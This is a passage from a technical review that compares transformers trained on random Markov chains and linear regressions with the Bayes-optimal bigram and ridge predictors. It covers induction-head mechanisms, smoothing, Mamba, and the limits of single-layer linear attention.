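The derivation assumed that the first state is independent of the transition matrix. Edelman and colleagues instead draw it from the chain's *stationary distribution*, $\pi_P$, which gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state. The likelihood then keeps the factor $\pi_P(x_1)$, which depends on every row of $P$ in a complicated way, so the posterior is no longer a product of Dirichlet densities. Edelman and colleagues note that the bigram formula is therefore only approximately optimal for their data.

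A chain with two states, A and B, is simple enough to calculate the difference. Let $a$ be the probability of leaving A and $b$ the probability of leaving B, both with uniform priors. The chain's long-run share of time in A is $b/(a+b)$. If the prompt is the single token A, no moves have occurred and the bigram formula gives a probability of 1/2 that the next token is also A. The exact probability is

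$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(1-a)\,\tfrac{b}{a+b}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{b}{a+b}\big]} = \frac{4 \ln 2 - 1}{3} \approx 0.59 .$$

Finding the chain in A is evidence that it spends much of its time there, and chains that do so tend to stay in A.

The difference shrinks quickly as the prompt gets longer. Suppose a prompt starts and ends in A and contains each of the four possible moves five times, which makes 21 tokens. The bigram formula gives a probability of 0.50 for staying in A, and the exact answer is about 0.52. With fifty of each move, the formula still gives 0.50 and the exact answer is about 0.502.

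The factor $\pi_P(x_1)$ enters the likelihood once, while each move adds another factor. As moves accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a narrow range of matrices, over which $\pi_P(x_1)$ is nearly constant and so almost cancels when the posterior is normalised. To a first approximation, the correction to the forecast is the posterior variance of the transition probability times the slope of $\ln \pi_P(x_1)$. Both the variance and the correction shrink in proportion to $1/N_i$.

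Many analyses avoid this complication. Aswadi and colleagues treat the first state as given and omit its probability from the likelihood. Bayesian work on hidden Markov models, in which the chain itself is unobserved, often uses a fixed initial distribution instead of the stationary one, according to *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (2012). In experiments that do start from the stationary distribution, the correction matters mainly for the first few predictions. A transformer that predicted 0.59 in the example would seem slightly wrong if compared with the bigram formula, even though its prediction would be optimal.

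### Random linear regressions

In the regression task, the prompt contains $n$ examples with $y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$. The weight vector $w$ has $d$ entries and comes from $\mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I)$, and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$. Stack the inputs as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. The experimenters choose the inputs without reference to $w$, so their distribution cancels in Bayes' rule. What remains is the density of the noise and that of the prior:

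$$\ln p(w \mid X, y) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2} \lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{const} .$$

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain $w$ gives $-\frac12 w^\top \Lambda w + w^\top b$, with

$$\Lambda = \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}, \qquad b = \frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} .$$

Completing the square turns this into $-\frac12 (w - \Lambda^{-1} b)^\top \Lambda\, (w - \Lambda^{-1} b)$ plus a constant, which is the log density of a Gaussian with mean $\Lambda^{-1} b$ and covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. Writing $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the posterior mean and covariance are

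$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad \Sigma = \sigma^2 (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} .$$

The posterior mean is the solution of *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights that minimise $\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. This is because multiplying the log posterior by $-2\sigma^2$ gives this expression, up to a constant, and a Gaussian density is highest at its mean. Here the prior and the noise determine the penalty $\lambda$, which statisticians often choose by trial and error in other settings. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives each weight a prior variance of 1, so the right penalty in its experiments equals the noise variance. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and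 Doğan, 2025) carries out the same derivation for Gaussian priors with any mean and covariance.

For a new input $x$, the posterior predictive is also Gaussian:

$$y \mid x, X, y_{1:n} \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(\hat{w} \cdot x,\;\; \sigma^2 + x^\top \Sigma\, x \big) .$$

Its mean, $\hat{w} \cdot x$, is the optimal prediction under squared loss.

The optimal prediction depends on the noise and the prior only through the ratio $\lambda$. A task family with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau = 2$ has the same ridge predictor as one with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\tau = 1$, but the first family's predictive variance is four times as large.

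The posterior covariance of the weights can be computed from the inputs before any $y$ is observed. Even a very surprising output would not widen the posterior. For transition probabilities, by contrast, the spread of the Dirichlet posterior depends on which moves occurred as well as on how many there were.

### Ridge regression and least squares

Without noise, the penalty $\lambda$ goes to zero, and the limit of the ridge predictor depends on whether there are enough examples to determine the weights.

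With at least $d$ examples whose inputs span all $d$ dimensions, $X^\top X$ has an inverse and the limit is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

This is ordinary least squares. On noiseless data it recovers $w$ exactly.

With fewer than $d$ examples, $X^\top X$ has no inverse and infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The identity $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$ still gives the limit, as long as no input is a combination of the others:

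$$\hat{w} = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y .$$

This is the *minimum-norm* solution, the shortest vector that fits all the examples. Any other solution equals $\hat{w} + v$ for some $v$ with $Xv = 0$. Because $\hat{w}$ is a combination of the inputs, it is perpendicular to $v$, and by Pythagoras $\lVert \hat{w} + v \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2$. In Bayesian terms, all perfect fits have the same likelihood, so the posterior over them has the shape of the prior, a bell curve centred on the fit closest to zero.

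Each noiseless example removes the uncertainty in one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If the inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates and $\tau = 1$, the expected squared error of the optimal prediction after $n$ examples is $d - n$ until it reaches zero. With 20 weights, as in Garg and colleagues' setting, the error is 20 before any examples, 10 after 10 examples and 0 after 20.

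When the outputs are noisy, ordinary least squares is no longer optimal, and it can be very bad when the number of examples is close to the number of weights. For the same kind of inputs and $n \ge d + 2$, its expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the new output, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1} .$$

Raventós and colleagues mostly use 8 weights and a noise variance of 0.25. In that setting, least squares has infinite expected error with 8 or 9 examples, because the inputs are sometimes nearly linearly dependent and it then fits the noise with very large weights. Its expected error is 2.0 with 10 examples and 0.29 with 16. Always predicting zero has an expected error of 8. The ridge predictor is optimal for this prior, so it does better than either on average at any prompt length with at least one example.

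### One example in two dimensions

An example from Aswadi and colleagues has two weights with $\tau = 1$ and a prompt with one input, $x = (1, 1)$, and its output, $y = 1$. Without noise, the data only require that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$ all fit, and the shortest vector that fits is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ the penalty is also 0.25, and

$$\hat{w} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/9 \\ 4/9 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 \\ 0.44 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac19 \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

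The weights are smaller than in the noiseless case because some of the output may have been noise. Their covariance is negative because their sum is fairly certain, so if one is larger, the other is probably smaller.

For a new input of $(1, 1)$, the optimal prediction is $8/9$, or about 0.89. The variance of $w \cdot x$ falls from 2 under the prior to $2/9$ under the posterior. Adding the noise variance gives a predictive variance of about 0.47.

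For a new input of $(1, -1)$, the optimal prediction is $4/9 - 4/9 = 0$. The variance of $w \cdot x$ is $(5 + 5 + 8)/9 = 2$, the same as under the prior, because the example gives no information about the difference between the weights. The predictive variance is $2 + 0.25 = 2.25$, so the standard deviation is 1.5. Without noise, the predictive variance is 2. The prediction of zero is therefore nearly useless as a guide to the actual output, though no other prediction has a lower expected squared error.

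### What the predictors need from the prompt

Both predictors can be computed from a short summary of the prompt. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary that gives the same posterior as the full data. For the Markov chain, if the first state does not depend on the matrix, the $k^2$ transition counts are sufficient, and the predictor also needs the current state. With three states, there are nine counts, however long the prompt is. If the first state is drawn from the stationary distribution, the summary must also include the first state. *A reversible infinite HMM using normalised random measures* (2014) notes this for Markov exchangeable sequences in general.

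For regression, the summary consists of $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, since the posterior mean and covariance depend on the data only through these. Because $X^\top X$ is symmetric, the two together hold $d(d+1)/2 + d$ numbers. With 20 weights that is 230, however many examples the prompt contains. Yan and colleagues name the ridge solution $\hat{w}$ as the statistic that a transformer must encode. This is enough to make the current prediction but not to update the weights, because how far a new example should move them depends on $X^\top X$.

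Both summaries are sums over positions in the prompt. Each new transition in the Markov chain adds one to a single count, and each new regression example adds $x x^\top$ to $X^\top X$ and $y x$ to $X^\top y$. Attention is well suited to computing these sums because it takes weighted averages over positions. The regression predictor must also invert a matrix, or do something equivalent, while the bigram predictor needs only a division.

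The sufficient statistics depend on what the prior leaves unknown. If the noise variance were unknown, the regression summary would also need $y^\top y$, which is used to measure how well the best weights fit. If the chain could have a longer memory, counts of adjacent pairs would no longer be enough.

The influence of the prior fades in both cases as examples accumulate. Strelioff and colleagues show this for the chain by splitting the forecast into two parts. With $A = \sum_m \alpha_m$,

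$$\frac{c_{ij} + \alpha_j}{N_i + A} = \frac{N_i}{N_i + A} \cdot \frac{c_{ij}}{N_i} + \frac{A}{N_i + A} \cdot \frac{\alpha_j}{A} .$$

The forecast is an average of the observed frequency and the prior mean, with weights proportional to $N_i$ and $A$. In the six-token example, the uniform prior has a weight of 3/5. If the chain had left state 2 two hundred times instead of twice, again going half the time to 2 and half to 3, that weight would be 3/203. The forecasts for state 1 under $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ would fall from 0.20 and 0.04 to 0.005 and 0.0005. The absolute difference almost disappears, but the forecasts still differ by a factor of ten for a move that has never occurred. If the chain then made that move, the log loss would be about 2.3 higher under $\alpha = 0.1$.

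Ridge regression makes the same compromise separately in each direction. Let $v$ be a unit eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $s^2$, which is the sum of the squared components of the inputs along $v$. If $s^2 > 0$, the component of $\hat{w}$ along $v$ is the least-squares value multiplied by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda} .$$

In the two-dimensional example, $s^2 = 2$ along the direction $(1, 1)$, so the factor is $2/2.25 = 8/9$, which reduces 0.5 to 0.44. For inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, $s^2$ grows roughly in proportion to $n$ in every direction, so after 100 examples a penalty of 0.25 would change the weights by well under one per cent.

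The prior can still affect predictions after a long prompt. The counts for a state grow only when the chain visits it, so the forecast for a rarely visited state can still come mostly from the prior after thousands of tokens. In linear regression, a thousand copies of the input $(1, 1)$ would fix the sum of the two weights almost exactly but leave the variance of their difference at 2. The data can eventually outweigh a Dirichlet or Gaussian prior because both, unlike a prior over a finite set of tasks, give positive density to every region of possible tasks.

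## How do transformers trained on Markov chains compare with the optimal predictor?

A transformer with only two attention layers can get close to the optimal predictor for random Markov chains after first learning simpler predictors. Edelman and colleagues found this with very small networks, which had no feed-forward layers and represented each position with 16 numbers. They trained the networks on 100-token sequences from random chains, mostly with two or three states and a uniform prior.

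### Three stages of training

During training, Edelman and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of three fixed strategies: a uniform guess, the unigram predictor and the bigram predictor. At first the network gave every state about the same probability. The loss then fell quickly, and the predictions became similar to the unigram predictor's. After that the loss improved only slightly for a long time, until a second rapid drop brought it close to the Bayes-optimal value and the predictions close to the bigram predictor's. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the second drop came at different times.

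In a short calculation for two-state chains with a long prompt, the expected KL divergence from the true transition probabilities is about 0.21 for a uniform guess and 0.08 for the unigram frequencies. For the bigram predictor, it is about 0.01 after 100 tokens and continues to shrink. The unigram predictor therefore achieves more than half of the possible improvement over a uniform guess without using the order of the tokens.

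The same pattern appeared when each token depended on the previous two. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with three attention heads per layer on 200-token sequences of this kind. Heads are attention operations that run side by side in a layer. During training, the forecasts first resembled a uniform guess, then forecasts based on unigram, bigram and finally trigram statistics, with plateaus between these stages. The final loss was again close to optimal. Networks with one head per layer never did better than bigram statistics.

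The unigram stage may slow learning. To test this, Edelman and colleagues varied how informative the state frequencies were in the training data. At one extreme, the two rows of the transition matrix were nearly the same, so the unigram predictor was nearly optimal. At the other, the rows were near mirror images, so both states were about equally common in the long run and their frequencies didn't help predict the next state. Networks trained on the mirror-image chains learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution.

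The comparison also changes how much a predictor can gain by using token order, which is about 0.19 with exact mirror images and 0.08 in the original data. Some of the faster learning could therefore come from this larger gain rather than from the absence of the unigram solution.

### The statistical induction head

Researchers had already found *induction heads* in language models. These are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Edelman and colleagues use the term *statistical induction head* for a version that averages over all the earlier occurrences. It needs two attention layers. The six-token prompt 1 2 2 3 1 2 shows how it works:

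| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Previous token, copied by the first layer | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second-layer attention from position 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it and copies that token. Position 4 then holds its own token, 3, and the previous token, 2.
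2. In the second layer, the last position has the current token, 2, as its query. The keys are the copied tokens, so positions 3 and 4 match.
3. The values are the positions' own tokens. Averaging over the two matches gives half a vote to state 2 and half to state 3.

The output is (0, 0.5, 0.5), the raw bigram frequencies. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with suitable weights can approximate this computation as closely as desired. If each match has score $c$ and every other position has score 0, the softmax gives each match $e^c$ times the weight of any other position, so for large $c$ nearly all the attention goes to the matches.

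By the end of training, the networks had the same attention patterns. In the first layer, each token attended to the one before it, and in the second layer, the last token attended to tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences.

A single layer cannot do this in the same way. Before the first attention layer, the vector at each position describes only the token at that position, so one layer can weight earlier tokens by what they are and how far back they are, but not by what preceded them. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer networks for eight times as long, with and without feed-forward layers and with two kinds of position information, and none did noticeably better than the unigram predictor.

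### How training finds the circuit

To study how the two layers develop together, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simpler model without a softmax. At position $t$, its score for next state $j$ is

$$f_j = \sum_{p=1}^{t} \mathbb{1}[x_p = j] \sum_{s=1}^{p} v_{p-s}\, W_{x_t,\,x_s} ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[x_p = j]$ is 1 if the token at position $p$ is $j$ and 0 otherwise. The number $v_r$ stands in for the first layer and is the weight on the token $r$ places back. The matrix $W$ stands in for the second layer and scores how well two tokens match. If $v_1 = 1$, the other $v_r$ are 0 and $W$ is the identity matrix, $f_j$ is the number of earlier moves from the current state to $j$. If only $v_0$ is 1 and every entry of $W$ is 1, $f_j$ is the unigram count.

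The analysis follows two steps of gradient descent on two-state chains, starting with all entries of $W$ equal and all $v_r$ equal. In the first step, the diagonal entries of $W$, which score a token against itself, grow about four times as much as the others, so the second layer starts to develop correctly at once. The first layer does not yet do so, because it makes no difference which token it copies while $W$ scores every pair of tokens alike. The gradient for $v_r$ in this step is largest at $r = 0$, which favours the current token, as in the unigram solution. By the second step, $W$ scores matching tokens higher, so $v_1$ becomes the largest of the $v_r$.

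The second step also increases the weights for tokens three, five and seven places back, which don't help the bigram predictor. Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in the first layer of real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss. This is good evidence that the simple model captures part of the real process. The evidence that real transformers learn the second layer first was less clear, as they acknowledge.

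They also prove that two steps can reach the bigram solution under restrictive conditions. The second step uses different data, drawn from nearly fair mirror-image chains, and weight decay that removes what is left of the old weights. The proof also requires very long sequences and carefully chosen learning rates. Both results replace log loss with a margin loss, which penalizes the network only when the correct token's score fails to exceed the others by a set amount, and they make that amount so large that the loss is linear in the scores. This loss rewards high scores for the right tokens but not accurate probabilities, so the analysis can explain why the attention pattern forms but not how the network smooths its counts.

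The simple model also doesn't fully explain the plateau, because it spent little or no time at the unigram solution when Edelman and colleagues trained it on log loss. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies the plateau in a simplified transformer trained on log loss. It constructs weights that implement lower-order predictors such as unigrams, and shows that the gradient at those weights approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger. Gradient descent would then move very slowly near these solutions, even though they are not optimal.

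### Where does the smoothing come from?

The induction head described above outputs raw frequencies, while the optimal predictor adds a constant to each count. Softmax attention returns proportions, so in the six-token example the head would give the same output if the chain had left state 2 a hundred times instead of twice, still going to state 2 half the time and state 3 the other half. The optimal forecast would change from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to about (0.01, 0.495, 0.495). A later layer that receives only the proportions therefore cannot produce both forecasts.

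Edelman and colleagues touch on this in a footnote about a different problem. Networks trained on log loss normally exponentiate their outputs and normalise them, whereas the head's outputs are already frequencies. Their suggestion is to replace each frequency $x$ with $ax + b$. The constant $b$ cancels in the normalisation, which leaves

$$q_j = \frac{\exp(a\, c_{ij}/N_i)}{\sum_m \exp(a\, c_{im}/N_i)} .$$

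They report that this can come close to the Bayes-optimal loss in practice. It smooths the forecast, since no probability is ever zero, but the amount of smoothing does not depend on the amount of data.

For two states and very long prompts, the best value of $a$ is about 2.6, and the expected extra log loss, averaged over uniformly drawn rows, is about 0.005. With the same $a$, the extra loss is about 0.11 when the prompt contains only two transitions from the current state. For example, if both transitions went to the same state, the readout gives that state a probability of 0.93, while the optimal forecast is 0.75. Edelman and colleagues evaluated their networks at the last token, where the counts are usually large, so a nearly optimal loss there is weak evidence of how a network handles small counts.

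Attention can also produce the optimal formula exactly, as the following derivation shows. Suppose the prompt begins with a special start token, which is the same in every sequence. Let $A = \sum_m \alpha_m$, and let the second layer give every matching position the score $s$ and the start token the score $s + \ln A$. All other positions have scores so low that their weights vanish. After the softmax, each of the $N_i$ matches has weight $1/(N_i + A)$ and the start token has weight $A/(N_i + A)$. If the start token's value vector is the prior mean, with entries $\alpha_j/A$, the output for state $j$ is

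$$\frac{c_{ij}}{N_i + A} + \frac{A}{N_i + A} \cdot \frac{\alpha_j}{A} = \frac{c_{ij} + \alpha_j}{N_i + A} .$$

With $k$ states and every $\alpha_j$ equal to $\alpha$, the start token needs a uniform value vector and $k\alpha$ times the weight of a single match. In the six-token example with $\alpha = 1$, each of the two matches gets a weight of 1/5 and the start token gets 3/5, so the forecast is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If the current state has not occurred before, the start token gets all the attention and the forecast is the prior mean, which is correct.

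D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove this for equal constants and show that trained networks use the mechanism. Their chains had five tokens and a memory of two steps, so there were 25 contexts and the counts were often small. With a start token, the trained networks attended to exact matches and to the start token, and their forecasts were close to optimal at every position. However, the experimenters fixed the start token's vector to be uniform, so the networks had to learn only how much attention to give that token.

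Networks without a start token smoothed in a different way, by giving some attention to positions that matched the current context only partly or not at all. For a chain with a memory of one step, suppose a matching position has $1 + \gamma$ times the weight of any other. If the $n$ positions that the head attends to contain state $j$ a total of $n_j$ times, the output is

$$\frac{\gamma\, c_{ij} + n_j}{\gamma N_i + n} = \frac{c_{ij} + n_j/\gamma}{N_i + n/\gamma} .$$

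This is the bigram predictor with $n_j/\gamma$ imaginary moves to state $j$. The imaginary moves average $\alpha$ per state if $\gamma = n/(k\alpha)$, which is 33 for three states, 99 positions and a uniform prior. The rule only approximates the optimal predictor, because the right $\gamma$ depends on the length of the prompt and because states that are common in the prompt get more imaginary moves than rare ones, although the prior treats all states alike. D'Angelo and colleagues nonetheless found that this kind of smoothing came close to the optimal predictor when the attention scale was adjusted to the prompt's length, and that trained networks behaved similarly.

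They also tried a prior in which contexts that end in the same token tend to have similar transition probabilities, so partial matches are evidence about the current context. The trained networks attended to partial matches even when a start token was available, and did substantially better than any rule that adds a fixed constant to each count.

The two mechanisms give different forecasts when the current token has not appeared earlier in the prompt. A head that spreads its attention over non-matching positions will predict the overall token frequencies, while a start token can supply the prior mean. Feder and Urbanke ran a test of this kind on chains with 64 states. When the prior favoured no state over any other, their transformer's forecast after a new token was almost uniform. Its loss was within 0.0005 bits of that of a uniform guess, while forecasts based on token counts did worse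 than a uniform guess. In that model, at least, the smoothing did not come from token frequencies.

Feder and Urbanke offer another explanation of the smoothing, in which attention gathers the counts and a feed-forward layer learns the add-one rule. The feed-forward layer would then need the number of matches, $N_i$, as well as the proportions. A start token could provide this number, because its share of the attention, $A/(N_i + A)$, falls as $N_i$ rises. Their loss measurements cannot show whether the smoothing happens in the attention or after it.

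On the same 64-state chains, which also varied in how concentrated their rows were, a two-layer transformer's largest gap from the optimal predictor was 0.087 bits per token. The largest gaps for two four-layer transformers with the same training budget were 0.037 and 0.041 bits.

### What other networks can represent

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that finding the earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it requires an exponentially larger transformer with one layer than with two. The result is about how size grows on an exact copying task, so it does not by itself rule out a good one-layer predictor for a chain with two or three states. Edelman and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that case.

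*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each can represent, for a chain of any order $m$, the frequencies of the tokens that followed earlier copies of the last $m$ tokens. Earlier constructions needed either $m$ heads in a layer or a third layer. The work it builds on combines the last $m$ tokens into one weighted average, with weights proportional to powers of three, so that different contexts give different vectors. These constructions use feed-forward layers and normalisation, which Edelman and colleagues' networks did not have. Without them, according to *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024), two layers with one head each cannot form the necessary induction head for orders of four or more, under an additional assumption. The trigram task has order two, so this bound does not explain why the single-head networks failed on it. The two-layer construction outputs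 raw frequencies, so smoothing would need a further mechanism.

Networks without attention can match the optimal predictor with fewer layers than transformers. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba, a recurrent architecture with a fixed-size memory. A single-layer Mamba closely followed the optimal smoothed forecasts along the whole sequence. A two-layer transformer followed them less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed to follow them.

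Mamba uses a convolution to combine each token with the few before it, which serves the same purpose as the first attention layer of an induction head. Bondaschi and colleagues found that the network failed without the convolution, but a simplified version that kept it and dropped the other two components they tested performed as well as the full network. The convolution's window has to cover the current token and the $m$ before it.

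Smoothing is easier for Mamba because its memory is a sum rather than an average. At each step, the network multiplies the old memory by a decay factor and adds a contribution from the latest transition. In the trained networks, the decay factor was close to 1, so the memory could hold counts. The output layer then only has to add a constant to the relevant counts and normalise. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that the simplified version of Mamba can represent the optimal formula exactly for first-order chains if it divides its outputs by their sum instead of using a softmax.

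A two-state chain of order $m$ has $2^m$ contexts to count. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that any recurrent network that stays close to the optimal forecasts needs a memory that grows in proportion to $2^m$, however many layers it has. A transformer avoids this requirement because it keeps the whole prompt available and can count the matches for the current context when it needs them.

A one-layer transformer can make some use of Markovian data if the prompt already lays out the transitions. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) study prompts that contain many short two-state chains with the same transition matrix, followed by one chain whose last state is missing. Each complete chain occupies one position, so the model doesn't need an earlier layer to copy the previous token. They remove the softmax, train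 on squared loss, and derive the best possible weights for chains of length two.

Even with the best weights, the network's predictions are far from Bayes-optimal. For chains of length two, its output is always a multiple of the query chain's first state, coded as 0 or 1. If that state is 0, the network predicts 0 regardless of the examples, although the average probability of moving to state 1 is one half. For longer chains, Ding and colleagues find the optimum of a larger problem in which the weights can vary more freely, and prove that recovering actual attention weights that achieve it is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can recover them exactly in every case, but gradient descent could still find good approximate weights.

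## How do transformers trained on linear regression compare with the optimal predictor?

Large transformers trained on random linear regressions make almost exactly the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is least squares for noiseless outputs and ridge regression for noisy ones. Small transformers are less accurate, and a single layer of linear attention stays far from the optimum no matter how long it trains. The main difficulty is computing the matrix inverse in the ridge formula, which is different for every prompt.

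### The first experiments

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on noiseless linear regression problems with 20 weights. Each of the 500,000 training steps used 64 new prompts, so training covered 32 million different weight vectors. The optimal predictor for these data is minimum-norm least squares, and the transformer's error fell at about the same rate as that of least squares. When the squared error is divided by 20, always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and least squares reaches 0 after 20 examples. On this scale, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The gap at 20 examples may arise because 20 random inputs in 20 dimensions are often nearly linearly dependent, which magnifies small numerical errors.

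The network could not have reached these errors by recalling training tasks, because even the best-fitting of the 32 million training vectors would have an expected error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also held the examples fixed and measured the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. The gradient pointed almost exactly along the projection of $w$ onto the span of the inputs, which is the minimum-norm solution.

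A transformer learned a different predictor when it was trained on tasks in which only three of the 20 weights were nonzero. Its error was 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, where minimum-norm least squares would have 0.75 and 0.50. The Lasso, a standard method for sparse problems that penalises the absolute size of the weights, had 0.62 and 0.08. The architecture was the same as before, so the improvement over least squares came from the training distribution, as the Bayesian account implies. The Lasso is not Bayes-optimal for this prior, so the comparison does not show how close the transformer came to the optimum.

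When the regression problems had 50 weights, the transformer's loss barely fell in 500,000 training steps unless training began with easier problems, whose inputs varied in only five dimensions, and gradually added more dimensions.

### Noise and the ridge penalty

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) varied both the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$ to test whether a transformer shrinks its estimated regression weights by the right amount. Noiseless data cannot test this, because the right penalty is then zero. The problems had eight weights and up to 40 examples, and the main network had 16 layers and represented each position with 512 numbers.

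The table compares the transformer's predictions with those of ridge regression under several penalties. It gives the mean squared difference between them, normalised by dimension and in units of $10^{-5}$, for prompts with too few examples to determine the weights. The optimal penalty in each column is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

| Comparison predictor | $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 0$ | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
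| Least squares | **1.25** | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/16 | 11.0 | **3.29** | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | **3.86** | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | **3.30** | 68.1 |
| Ridge, penalty 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | **6.10** |

The optimal penalty gives the closest match in every column. The last three columns are the most informative because they share a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and differ only in the prior standard deviation, which falls from 1.5 to 1 to 0.75. The penalty that best described the transformer rose as the prior narrowed, so the transformer had adjusted to the spread of the weights as well as to the noise. The bold entries are also the transformer's excess loss over the optimal predictor, up to normalisation.

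On noiseless problems, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close to it. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Ridge regression is not optimal on noiseless data, so the behaviour of the middle group must have another cause than a prior belief in noise. An unfinished calculation is one possibility. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights and takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on the squared error. In a direction where $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue $s^2$, it recovers the fraction

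$$1 - (1 - \eta s^2)^T$$

of the least-squares value, while ridge regression recovers $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. Both fractions are close to 1 where the inputs vary a lot and close to 0 where they vary little. A resemblance to ridge regression at one noise level is therefore weak evidence of Bayesian prediction. The table is much stronger evidence, because the penalty moves with the noise and the prior as Bayes' rule requires.

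### The limits of a single layer

The architecture of Wu and colleagues' one-layer model keeps its predictions far from optimal. The layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax. Its estimate of $w$ is $\Gamma g$, where $g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ and the matrix $\Gamma$ is the same for every prompt. When the $d$ coordinates of each input are independent standard Gaussians and $\tau = 1$, the problem is the same in every direction, so the best $\Gamma$ is a multiple $c$ of the identity and the estimate is $cg$.

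Two averages determine the best $c$. The average of $g$ for a given $w$ is $w$ itself, so $\mathbb{E}[g \cdot w] = \mathbb{E}\lVert w \rVert^2 = d$. For the squared length of $g$, write $S = \frac1n \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. In the average of $S^2$, pairs of different examples contribute $(n-1)/n$ times the identity, and examples paired with themselves contribute $(d+2)/n$. The noise adds $\sigma^2 d/n$. Together,

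$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g \rVert^2 = d\,\frac{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2}{n} .$$

The expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the new output, is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert cg - w \rVert^2 = d\left[1 - 2c + c^2\,\frac{n+d+1+\sigma^2}{n}\right],$$

which is smallest at the multiplier already given for this model,

$$c = \frac{n}{n+d+1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{where the error equals } d(1-c) .$$

With 16 examples, eight weights and a noise variance of 0.25 (the last two as in Raventós et al. and Aswadi et al.), $c$ is 0.63 and the layer's error is about 2.9. On the same prompts, the error is 0.29 for ordinary least squares and about 0.26 for the ridge predictor. The layer would need prompts of 250 examples to reach 0.29.

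The layer does badly because it multiplies $X^\top y$ by the same matrix for every prompt. Ridge regression uses $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$, which depends on the prompt's inputs and so corrects for chance correlations among them. The layer can only correct for the average prompt. Even without noise, its error is $d(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, which never reaches zero, while least squares is exact from $n = d$ onwards. In Garg and colleagues' setting, the best single layer would have a normalized error of 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40, compared with 0.02 and 0.0006 for their 12-layer network.

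Wu and colleagues left open whether gradient descent finds this solution in an actual attention layer, whose loss is not convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that it can. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, on the expected loss over noiseless prompts. From suitable random starting weights that are small enough, it converges to a global minimum. If the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and the training prompts contain $N$ examples, the trained layer uses

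$$\Gamma = \left(\Lambda + \frac{\Lambda}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I\right)^{-1} .$$

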